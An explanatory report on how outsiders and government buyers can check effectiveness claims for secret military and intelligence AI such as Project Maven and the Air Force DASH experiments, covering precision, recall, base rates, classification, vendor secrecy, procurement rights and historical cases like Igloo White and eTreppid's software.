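# Checking claims that secret military and intelligence AI works

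## What is claimed, why it is secret and who may look

Defense and intelligence agencies use AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, sort large volumes of reports and suggest targets. The agencies and their suppliers make effectiveness claims, which are statements that a system achieves a stated result in use, such as finding a given share of the enemy vehicles in a stretch of video. These differ from claims that a system is lawful or secure, since a lawful and secure system may still find very little. Outsiders can seldom check effectiveness claims because the test data are usually classified and the models usually belong to companies that keep them secret.

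The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. The name now covers a family of tools for detecting and managing targets. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the software that users work with. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the workflow. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video, and each one appears on screen in a yellow box. A user checks the label and compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

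James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the start of the American war with Iran (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He said the number grew because people want the tool once they see its power. User numbers are poor evidence of that, because people also sign up for tools that their command has adopted, and in March the deputy defense secretary had ordered the department to make the software a formal, permanently budgeted program.

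### Four kinds of claim

Officials and vendors often treat four claims about a secret military or intelligence AI system as one, though each needs its own evidence. The claims are that the model is accurate, that the tool is fast, that a team makes better decisions with the tool, and that an operation goes better because of it.

Accuracy concerns the model alone. A tester measures it by showing the model images whose contents are already known and counting how many it gets right. These images should preferably come from a held-out test set, which the developer has never seen and cannot train on. The CSIS explainer contains several figures for speed and staffing but none for accuracy.

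Timing the work is enough to check a claim about speed. CSIS cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson in which an anonymous official credits large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. Someone could confirm both numbers without learning whether any of the targets were real. At the same error rate, a tenfold increase in speed also produces ten times as many wrong targets per day.

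Whether a team decides better depends on people as well as software. Analysts may dismiss a correct alert, or accept a wrong one because it came from the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. The direct test is to give comparable teams the same cases, let only some of them use the tool, and score their decisions. CSIS compares staffing instead. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a well-known targeting cell from the Iraq war, with roughly 20 people where the older cell had more than 2,000. The saving in labor is large if it holds up, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and CSIS gives no figure for the share of correct targets in either cell. CSIS also writes, without citing any measurement of judgment, that the software can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

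Claims about operations are the hardest to support. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. To know what Maven contributed, one would need to estimate what the same forces would have done without it. A count of strikes also doesn't show whether analysts had identified the targets correctly, or whether hitting them affected the war.

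### Recall, precision, base rate and ground truth

Even the narrowest of these claims takes more than one number. A vendor who calls a detector "90 percent accurate" might mean that it finds 90 percent of the real targets, or that 90 percent of its alerts are correct. Testers call the first quantity recall and the second precision:

Recall = real targets found ÷ all real targets = TP / (TP + FN)

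Precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of real targets the system flags, FN (false negatives) is the number it misses, and FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms. A system can raise its precision or its recall by letting the other fall. For example, a detector that flags every vehicle in sight has perfect recall but almost useless precision.

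Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items examined that are real targets. Take an invented detector that finds 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of other vehicles. Among 10,000 vehicles of which 100 are launchers, a base rate of 1 percent, it flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. Only about 15 percent of its alerts are right. Among 10,000 vehicles of which 2,000 are launchers, it flags 1,800 launchers and 400 others, and about 82 percent of its alerts are right. The detector is the same in both places. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

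Precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A precision figure from a test range crowded with targets is a poor guide to a system's precision when searching city traffic, unless the agency also releases the base rate.

All of these numbers depend on ground truth, the independently established facts against which a tester scores the system's outputs. On a test range, the staff know where the vehicles are because they parked them. In a war, somebody has to establish the facts afterwards, and if an analyst does so from the same image the system used, the score measures agreement with the analyst. An agency may know a system's precision in combat fairly well but have almost no idea of its recall, because users can follow up the alerts they see but have no list of the targets the system missed.

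### Classification and vendor secrecy

Classification legally restricts information to people who have both a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning that they need that particular information for an assigned task. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Officials choose the level according to whether disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A special access program further limits its details, or even the knowledge that it exists, to a named list of people, so an expert with a Top Secret clearance may never learn of it.

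Controlled unclassified information sits below these levels. It requires no clearance, but laws or government-wide policies still keep it from general release. Typical examples are export-controlled technical data and companies' confidential submissions. A test report can therefore contain no classified facts and still be withheld from the public. In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives issued guidance on handling both classified and controlled unclassified information with AI tools, presenting it as a way to combine rapid adoption with safeguards (ISOO 2026).

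Governments have good reasons to classify test results. An enemy who learned that a detector misses launchers under a certain kind of netting would use that netting. Test images can reveal how sharp a satellite's pictures are and where it was pointed, and intelligence reports used as test cases can expose the people who supplied them. The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed breakdowns of error by terrain, weather or camouflage. It is weaker for a single overall score, although an enemy could still learn something from that score about whether hiding is worth the effort.

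The same rules let officials hide failure. A program office that depends on next year's budget can announce a flattering figure and keep the rest of the test results classified, and outsiders cannot tell whether those results would be dangerous to release or merely embarrassing. The 2009 order prohibits classifying information to conceal inefficiency or error or to prevent embarrassment, which suggests that its drafters recognized the temptation. Needless secrecy also hampers the agencies' own work. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that, in an October 2026 memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission.

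Vendor secrecy means that a company withholds weights, training data, test results or logs under trade-secret law, licenses or contract terms. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. A rival with the weights could skip the cost of training, and an enemy could run the model privately and search for disguises that fool it. Companies also have a sound reason to keep test cases private, since a model trained on the answers will pass the test without having learned the task. But a vendor with a contract to renew has the same motive as the program office to withhold a bad result, and the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in 2025. Some of the best public description of Maven relies on unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed but its readers cannot see.

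Different people hold the two sets of secrets. A company's engineers may understand the model but lack clearance to see how it did in combat, while a cleared analyst may see the combat results but have no right to the weights or logs. Quite possibly, no one has enough of both to score the system properly.

In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the combined problem of opaque AI and government secrecy. One box is the AI, whose route from input to output even specialists struggle to explain, and the other is the secrecy around national security programs. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, explains how Deeks thinks the two defeat oversight. She expects government lawyers to have trouble tracing the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor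 trained it. Legislators may not know why an AI-enabled weapon failed or whether an AI tool produced a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks adds that companies might misrepresent how well their systems work or refuse to share data with the government.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to checking effectiveness claims than the model's opacity is. A tester can score a model that nobody understands, as long as they have the model, a fair set of cases and the right answers. Opacity matters more when conditions change, because someone who cannot explain why a detector works in one desert will find it hard to predict how well it will work in another.

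### Who may look inside

Several bodies have some right to see secret information. Members of Congress need no clearance, though their staff do, and the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees can demand secret briefings and files. The law lets the Secretary of Defense limit briefings on the most restricted special access programs to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. Patel doubts that members and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate technical material on AI even when they receive it.

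The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has a legal right to agency records, though intelligence agencies have long disputed how far that right extends. It employs auditors with security clearances. Inspectors general work inside an agency and have legal power to audit and investigate it. The Secretary of Defense can halt an inspector general's work on national security grounds, but Congress must then receive notice.

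The Pentagon's operational test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. Of all these bodies, it comes closest to having the main job of testing whether systems work. It reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The Secretary cut its staff sharply in 2025.

Oversight boards such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board sit within the executive branch but have some independence and access to classified information. That board has reviewed airport facial recognition, but its mission is privacy and liberty, and Patel thinks it would need a much wider one and far more money to cover national security AI. Deeks proposes a new expert board and a statute governing high-risk systems. Agencies also bring in outside experts with security clearances, often from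 research centers that depend on government contracts. These experts may have the technical skill that the other bodies lack, but the agency usually chooses them, frames the question and decides what they may publish.

In all of these cases, a clearance gives access to government files but does not by itself give anyone a right to a company's model weights or logs.

### Memorandum 11

The current American policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It uses the name Department of War, which the Department of Defense has also gone by since September 2025. The memorandum begins by claiming that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" but cites no evidence. Its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum,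 the department agreed in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Both classification and vendor secrecy will therefore apply to more and more systems.

Trump gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. Two White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate". Other officials had 90 days, until September 3, to draw up a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress supplies the money. A policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex were due by the same date.

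A limited web search in early December 2026 found none of the four, which doesn't settle whether the agencies have finished them. Officials may withhold the test methods, the annex is secret by design, and the range depends on funding. Even publishing the methods in full would show only how agencies intend to test. The memorandum does not order the release of any results, and its definitions of reliability and robustness set no minimum score.

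It replaced an October 2024 memorandum from the Biden White House (2024), which also had a classified annex. According to Patel, the older policy required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, with no provision for publishing the lists, and to release unclassified versions of annual oversight reports as far as practicable. Whether anything similar survives depends on the new governance policy.

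Former officials disagree less about the change from the Biden framework than the White House's language suggests. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden policies, sees more continuity than change. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes one real shift. The Biden framework sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary testing, while the new one brings testing inside the national security agencies. Testers there can use secret data that a civilian institute might never get, but they also work for the departments that want to field the systems. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, the founder of Project Maven, approved of the emphasis on testing and warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation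 is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

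## Accuracy and speed figures released by agencies and vendors

A published figure is often the only evidence outsiders can see about a secret system. To judge it, they need to know who measured it, against what ground truth, on which cases and compared with what. They also need to know whether it measures the model's accuracy, the tool's speed, the team's decisions or the operation's results. The published figures for Maven come with few of these details, and most of the figures are about speed.

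### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A vendor could avoid giving either recall or precision by quoting overall accuracy. For the invented launcher detector, that is the share of all vehicles that it labels correctly:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ all vehicles

TN (true negatives) is the number of other vehicles that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. The table shows results for 10,000 vehicles with different numbers of launchers, with recall still at 90 percent and the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

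| Launchers | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |

Accuracy hardly changes while precision rises from 2 percent to 95 percent. With 100 launchers, a broken detector that never raised an alert would be 99 percent accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles are not launchers. To reach 90 percent precision in the same case, the working detector could raise only 10 false alerts, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent.

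Targets in satellite images are usually rare. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that an object of interest fills about 2/100 of a percent of the field of view, or one part in 5,000. He was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes such images and has run much of Maven. If software divided an image into 5,000 patches, one of them containing the target, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false alerts per image. A useful detector needs a far lower false-alarm rate per patch. A tester should also state whether the score counts patches, objects or whole images.

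### Maven's accuracy

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that a Maven algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book on Maven in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Manson says in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that early models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

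Both accounts could be right. If the algorithm finds 80 of the 100 people and vehicles in a scene and raises 100 false alerts, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 44 percent. The accounts may also concern different places and different versions of the model.

The best-known comparison with human analysts comes from a Bloomberg report by Manson in early 2024. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. This is better evidence than the 80 percent figure because it includes a comparison group and is unlikely to be marketing, since the result is unflattering. But the summary omits the false-alarm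 rate, the number of images, who determined the correct answers, and whether the analysts and Maven saw the same images.

Even with those details, the two scores would not show whether analysts do better with Maven than without it. Finding that out requires testing analysts and Maven together. Suppose analysts keep everything they find themselves and accept every correct alert. If Maven finds only objects they would have found anyway, the pair still finds 84 percent. If the analysts and Maven miss objects independently of each other, the pair finds 1 − (0.16 × 0.40), or about 94 percent. The pair could also do worse than 84 percent if analysts stopped looking for objects that Maven had not flagged.

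The figures are also old, and the models change often. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Manson says in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), that Maven's models were poorly adapted to snow and tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that companies retrained them overnight. The military has probably replaced the models behind the 60 percent score. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has "improved dramatically" since 2024 but gives no accuracy figure, and a limited search in early December 2026 found none.

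### Maven's speed and staffing

Officials have released speed figures more readily than accuracy figures. In a May 2025 speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth said nothing in targeting is more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said the best measure of the NGA's year was how quickly it ran its models, and that the delay had improved by 80 percent in a year. He also announced that the NGA had accredited two models, one of which Maven uses, but he did not give their scores or the pass mark.

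It isn't clear which delay shrank. Whitworth spoke of time lags in running the models, whereas Defense One (2025) described the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target. The latter could include waiting for a satellite to pass and its image to arrive. If running the models takes 10 seconds of a 30-minute process, cutting that time by 80 percent saves 8 seconds.

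In the same speech, Whitworth did give an error figure for a less secret task, saying that software for processing maritime safety messages had reduced data entry errors by 35 percent. The NGA can evidently count errors and announce the change when the work concerns shipping hazards.

The choice of baseline can make an improvement look enormous. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, said that the corps had cut the time for a "digital target pass" from 743 minutes to under one. The 743 minutes came from the first trial in late 2020, when soldiers and Marines used the new system to find an inflatable tank standing in the open. The figure therefore compares the system's first attempt with its later performance, and does not show how long experienced soldiers took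 with the older methods.

Manson also reported in Bloomberg in 2024 that one targeting officer said they could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. That leaves about 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes, and the figure came with no count of wrong approvals. Kraus quotes a passage from the book in which an officer described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" That could mean the alerts were good or the officer had stopped checking them.

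The claim that 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 seems to go back to one source. Probasco wrote in August 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had demonstrated "an ability to match the performance" of the cell from the Iraq war. Probasco's team had interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and had watched one exercise. The report is about how the Army and its contractors developed the software, and it doesn't define performance or give data for the comparison.

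Later versions of the claim are firmer. The same month, Army Times wrote that the 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload." Whitworth said in 2025 that the corps had matched and even exceeded the older cell. By 2026, CSET was citing Probasco's report for the claim that 20 people had accomplished what took 2,000 in 2003. Unless Whitworth used unpublished data, these statements count as one piece of evidence.

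The headcounts may not be comparable either. Probasco mentions at least 21 companies that helped develop the system, and the figure of 20 presumably leaves out their engineers. It is unclear whether the 2,000 included similar support staff.

Some of the newer figures may also be the same estimate in different forms. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. This may well be the fivefold speedup that an anonymous NGA official described in Manson's book. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before the software, but gives no source for the earlier limit.

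### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published results from experiments that are closer to a proper test, called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team build planning tools over about two weeks, and the Air Force compares the results with those of people working unaided. The experiments concern planning, so they don't test whether software recognizes targets correctly.

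The second sprint, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), seven teams of developers first watched crews work without software, then designed tools for them. The final trials compared human-only teams with teams using the tools on speed, quantity and quality. The department said that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" but gave no accuracy score for the software or the humans.

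The speed advantage depends on how it is calculated. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while people produced 3 in 16 minutes. The software therefore produced about three times as many plans in total, and Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that it produced 400 times as many per unit of time. In its own release, the department reported 30 times as many options.

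None of these figures includes the time people need to check the plans. Claude said that some weren't viable. A tool might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon for use in cloudy weather. The department reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. It also reported that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. A tool with that score would give 90 invalid options out of 300, and somebody would have to find them. The department said one adjustment would have raised the score to over 90 percent, but developers who correct an algorithm after seeing its mistakes need to test it again on new problems.

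The Air Force published scores for both the tools and the people in the third sprint, held in September 2025. Both had to plan whole sequences of action, such as how bombers, refueling aircraft and electronic jamming should work together. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force release, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid." The best tools reached 97 percent and were up to 90 percent faster. If the scoring was fair, this is a large improvement in quality as well as speed.

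The 97 percent figure warrants caution. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, and Henley doesn't identify the judges or report whether they knew which plans came from software. Henley gives only the best result among the seven teams, not the average. The top score in a group tends to overstate the winner's ability, particularly when each competitor faces few problems. The organizers also introduced weather by hand, with scripted events such as airfield closures, because the simulation couldn't fully model it. Weather had exposed the bad plans in the previous sprint. The figure also covers only the software's own plans, not the performance of officers working with the software.

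Air Force officials have also tended to announce success before finishing the analysis. After one early experiment, Colonel Christopher Cannon said that the results "certainly exceeded human ability" but conceded that the team did not yet have reliable enough data for final conclusions, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. A larger experiment in May 2026 linked several tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program, said that the analysis was ongoing but that the early trends matched previous successes (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The most specific result in the article is one captain's estimate that the tool let a team finish five or six tasks in the time it previously took to finish one.

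The Air Force could answer many of these doubts fairly easily. It keeps the classification of DASH low so that allies can take part. It could probably release every team's scores and the scoring rules without revealing much to an enemy, and have outside officers judge the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

### Counting trucks in Laos

The Air Force assessed its own results on a far larger scale in Operation Igloo White, during the Vietnam War. From the late 1960s until the early 1970s, aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a computer center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Analysts there estimated where each convoy was heading, and controllers sent planes to attack it. By common estimates, the operation cost around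 $1 billion a year.

The sensors could detect a passing truck but not whether an attack had destroyed it. The Air Force relied mainly on the crews who had fired at the truck to judge that, often at night from gunships over the jungle. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71.

Other evidence conflicted with the claims. Reconnaissance planes found far fewer wrecks than the claims implied, and airmen joked about a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" that consumed them overnight. The missing wrecks didn't prove the claims false, because North Vietnamese crews towed some away and the jungle hid others. But Senate staff reported in 1971 that the Air Force's claims for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Imports and repairs could explain part of the excess, since a repaired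 truck could be counted twice.

The Air Force also tested its own scoring rules. In 1971 a gunship fired at parked trucks, and inspectors found that some of the trucks it hit could still run or needed only repairs. Under the existing rules, a crew could have reported those trucks as destroyed. The Air Force then tightened the rules. The test was sound because the inspectors could walk up to the trucks, which nobody could safely do in Laos.

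Officials in Washington did not agree on how much to discount the claims. The Senate staff found that many officials, including Air Force officers, took off about 30 percent. The CIA reportedly took off as much as 75 percent. A claim of 20,000 trucks would fall to 14,000 under the first discount and 5,000 under the second. That range was too wide for anyone to know whether the campaign was destroying trucks faster than North Vietnam could replace them. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the trail. The bombing may still have reduced the flow of supplies, but the truck counts were a poor guide to how much.

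This could happen without anyone lying, because crews reported what they thought they had seen, commanders wanted evidence of progress, and no one independent could inspect the road.

### When speed is worth having

Defenders of military AI reply that speed is valuable in itself. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) opens with the premise that American forces must decide faster than any adversary. A missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so identifying it correctly 12 hours later is of little use. In many cases, nobody would look at the images at all without software. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

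Software that recognizes fewer targets than analysts do could still lead to more hits if it is fast enough. Suppose that analysts recognize 84 percent of launchers, but only 20 percent of those are still in place when a weapon arrives. About 17 percent of all launchers can then be hit. If software recognizes only 60 percent, but works fast enough that 80 percent of those are still in place, 48 percent can be hit. The 20 and 80 percent figures are invented, and a defender of the software would have to measure the real values.

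The calculation also leaves out wrong targets, which a faster process reaches sooner too. Manson warns in GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. She told Texas Public Radio that people once took about 40 seconds to notice a farmer near a planned strike, in time to call it off. The algorithm had spotted the farmer much sooner. Faster detection would help only if the people giving the order saw the warning and had time to act on it.

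An agency could test whether speed is worth having by randomly assigning the software to some teams and comparing them with teams that work without it. It would time the whole process, including human checks, and count how many targets were correct and still in place at the end. Testers could also add known false alerts to the queue and see whether officers approve more of them at 80 decisions an hour than at 30.

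Such a trial would support only a claim about teams. To support a claim about a war, an agency would need independent evidence about the enemy, such as whether it launched fewer missiles or moved fewer supplies than it otherwise would have. In their interview, Bateman reminds Manson that the Pentagon has mistaken body counts for progress before.

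## What a government buyer can test when the vendor holds the model

A purchasing agency can get much better evidence than outsiders, because it has the secret images and reports that a tool must work on, and it has money that the vendor wants. The agency doesn't have to own the model, but it needs permission to run the model on its own data, keep the outputs and share the results. The best time to get that permission is before it signs the contract.

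### Contract terms

Under long-standing Pentagon purchasing rules, the government's rights in software and technical data depend mainly on who paid to develop them. If the government paid for all of the development, it usually gets unlimited rights and can give the material to anyone, including a rival company. If both sides paid, it can normally use the material for government purposes and share it with other contractors doing government work. If the company paid, the government may be able to do little more than run the software and keep a backup copy. Companies pay to develop most AI models themselves, so the government gets narrow rights unless it bargains for more.

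When the government buys a commercial product, it generally accepts the same license as other customers, except for terms that conflict with federal law. These licenses will probably cover more purchases over time. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) notes that President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to buy commercial products as far as practicable.

The Pentagon can also use other transaction agreements, which are contracts for research, prototypes or follow-on production that are exempt from most of the normal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies. A buyer with good lawyers and engineers could use this freedom to secure thorough testing, but a hurried buyer could end up with fewer rights than the standard rules would have given it. GAO has warned that these agreements risk reducing accountability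 and transparency.

Some commercial licenses include a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s embarrassed the database company Oracle. Depending on the wording, such a clause could let an agency test a tool but prevent it from showing the score to another agency considering buying it.

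Logs matter most once the tool is in use. A good log records each input, the output, the version of the model and what the user did next. To estimate recall, the share of real targets that the tool flags, the agency also needs the images that raised no alert, so it can search a random sample of them for missed targets. Suppose a tool correctly flags 800 launchers and leaves 100,000 images unflagged. If analysts search a random 1,000 of the unflagged images and find 2 launchers, the tool has probably missed about 200, which puts its recall at about 80 percent. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 97 percent.

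When a vendor runs its tool as a service, its own servers may hold the logs. Most of the contracts that GAO studied in depth were for services.

For testing purposes, an updated model is a new product. A contract can require the vendor to announce each change, label each version and keep the old one running until the buyer has repeated its tests. Memorandum 11 calls for contract clauses that prohibit unapproved vendor changes, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). But if officials approve a change without retesting, their approval is little evidence that the updated model works.

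### What GAO found

GAO examined AI buying at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. Between October 2024 and April 2026, its auditors interviewed officials and analyzed 44 contracts and agreements behind 13 purchases. Four of the purchases were military: a targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, an Army program for shared AI infrastructure and testing, an Air Force chatbot, and Maven. The auditors chose these four for variety from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so their findings may not hold for the rest of the Pentagon. They did not measure how well any of the AI works.

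Some agencies started with a need and looked for a product, while others took what a vendor offered. The General Services Administration, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot it hadn't asked for. GAO found that vendor-driven buying can bring new features to users sooner. But if the contract has no terms about AI, the agency runs a greater risk of rising costs and of model drift, a decline in reliability over time. If the agency never wrote down what it needed, it also has no agreed standard for judging the product.

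The Pentagon had sought out Maven, but it too began without a clear standard. Officials at the NGA told GAO that the department first funded the program without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. They later found they couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts, which suggests that the early vendors didn't have to meet a minimum accuracy. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before making larger commitments, but GAO does not report the scores.

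Agencies also had trouble securing the rights they needed. Maven's lawyers, managers and contracting staff held a two-day meeting on data rights, and officials still wanted more training. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't share the outputs of a damage-assessment model with other federal and state agencies because it had not obtained the right to do so when it awarded the contract. For another tool, which helped to write disaster plans, FEMA met a deadline by using an existing contract, but its terms prevented FEMA from requiring the vendor to do further testing.

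Even agencies that learned something about a tool's performance often failed to record it. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart and expected it to do worse in regions missing from its training images. They told the vendor but left no record for other buyers. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicide risk because it decided the tool did not improve on existing ones enough to justify the cost. Buyers should make that kind of comparison, but the department did not record the lessons, even though it was buying other tools for the same purpose.

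Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble deciding how to test AI. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued sensible guidance that independent tests should use data the vendor can't see and that resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible. But the guidance excludes national security systems, so it does not bind the buyers of most secret military and intelligence tools.

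GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration each require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared repository. All four agreed. The repository could keep later buyers from repeating FEMA's mistakes with data rights, but GAO did not recommend that agencies test every tool before buying it or publish the scores.

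### Dennis Montgomery's software

Two decades earlier, the CIA had acted on the output of a vendor's secret software without an adequate test. The vendor, Dennis Montgomery, had founded eTreppid Technologies in Nevada with the financier Warren Trepp. By 2003 the Air Force and Special Operations Command had given the company contracts for software that was supposed to recognize objects and faces in drone video.

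*Montgomery v. Risen* (Contreras, 2016), a ruling in a later libel suit, recounts how one demonstration allegedly went. Montgomery carried a toy bazooka across a field while military officers watched a screen indoors. When the software seemed to recognize the weapon, an image of a bazooka appeared on the screen. Trepp told the FBI that Montgomery had used a hidden phone to signal an employee, who pressed a key to bring up the image. Montgomery denies this, and says that former employees lied and that an Air Force report verified the tests.

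The CIA was interested in a different product, software that Montgomery said could find codes al-Qaeda had hidden in the on-screen banner of Al Jazeera's broadcasts. Some of the supposed codes were "AF," "AA" or "UA" followed by digits, which CIA officials read as flight numbers. Others looked like map coordinates. Montgomery says the CIA came to him with the idea of analyzing the broadcasts. Senior officials in the agency's science directorate vouched for the results, and in December 2003 the agency's director, George Tenet, took them to President Bush.

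The government raised the national terror alert from yellow to orange, and about 30 flights were canceled. Younge's *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera terror messages* lists the White House, Seattle's Space Needle and Tappahannock, a Virginia town of about 2,000 people, among the supposed targets. Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009) reports that Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, told the public the warning came from "credible sources." The journalist James Risen later reported that officials at a White House meeting had briefly discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic.

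Some of the grounded flights were French, and French officials demanded to know where the information came from. *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* (Daub, 2014) reports that French engineers then studied the technology and concluded that the broadcast images had too few pixels to contain the messages. Anyone could record the broadcasts, so the CIA could have asked its own engineers the same question before Christmas.

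The agency could also have run the software itself, without Montgomery or his staff in the room. A simple check would have been to feed in the same recording twice under different names and see whether the same codes came out. Matching codes could still have been wrong, since a faulty program can make the same mistake twice. To test whether the codes were real, the agency would have needed recordings whose contents it already knew, such as some in which its engineers had hidden messages, mixed with others that had none. If a coin toss decided which of 20 recordings contained a message, someone guessing would sort them all correctly about once in a million attempts.

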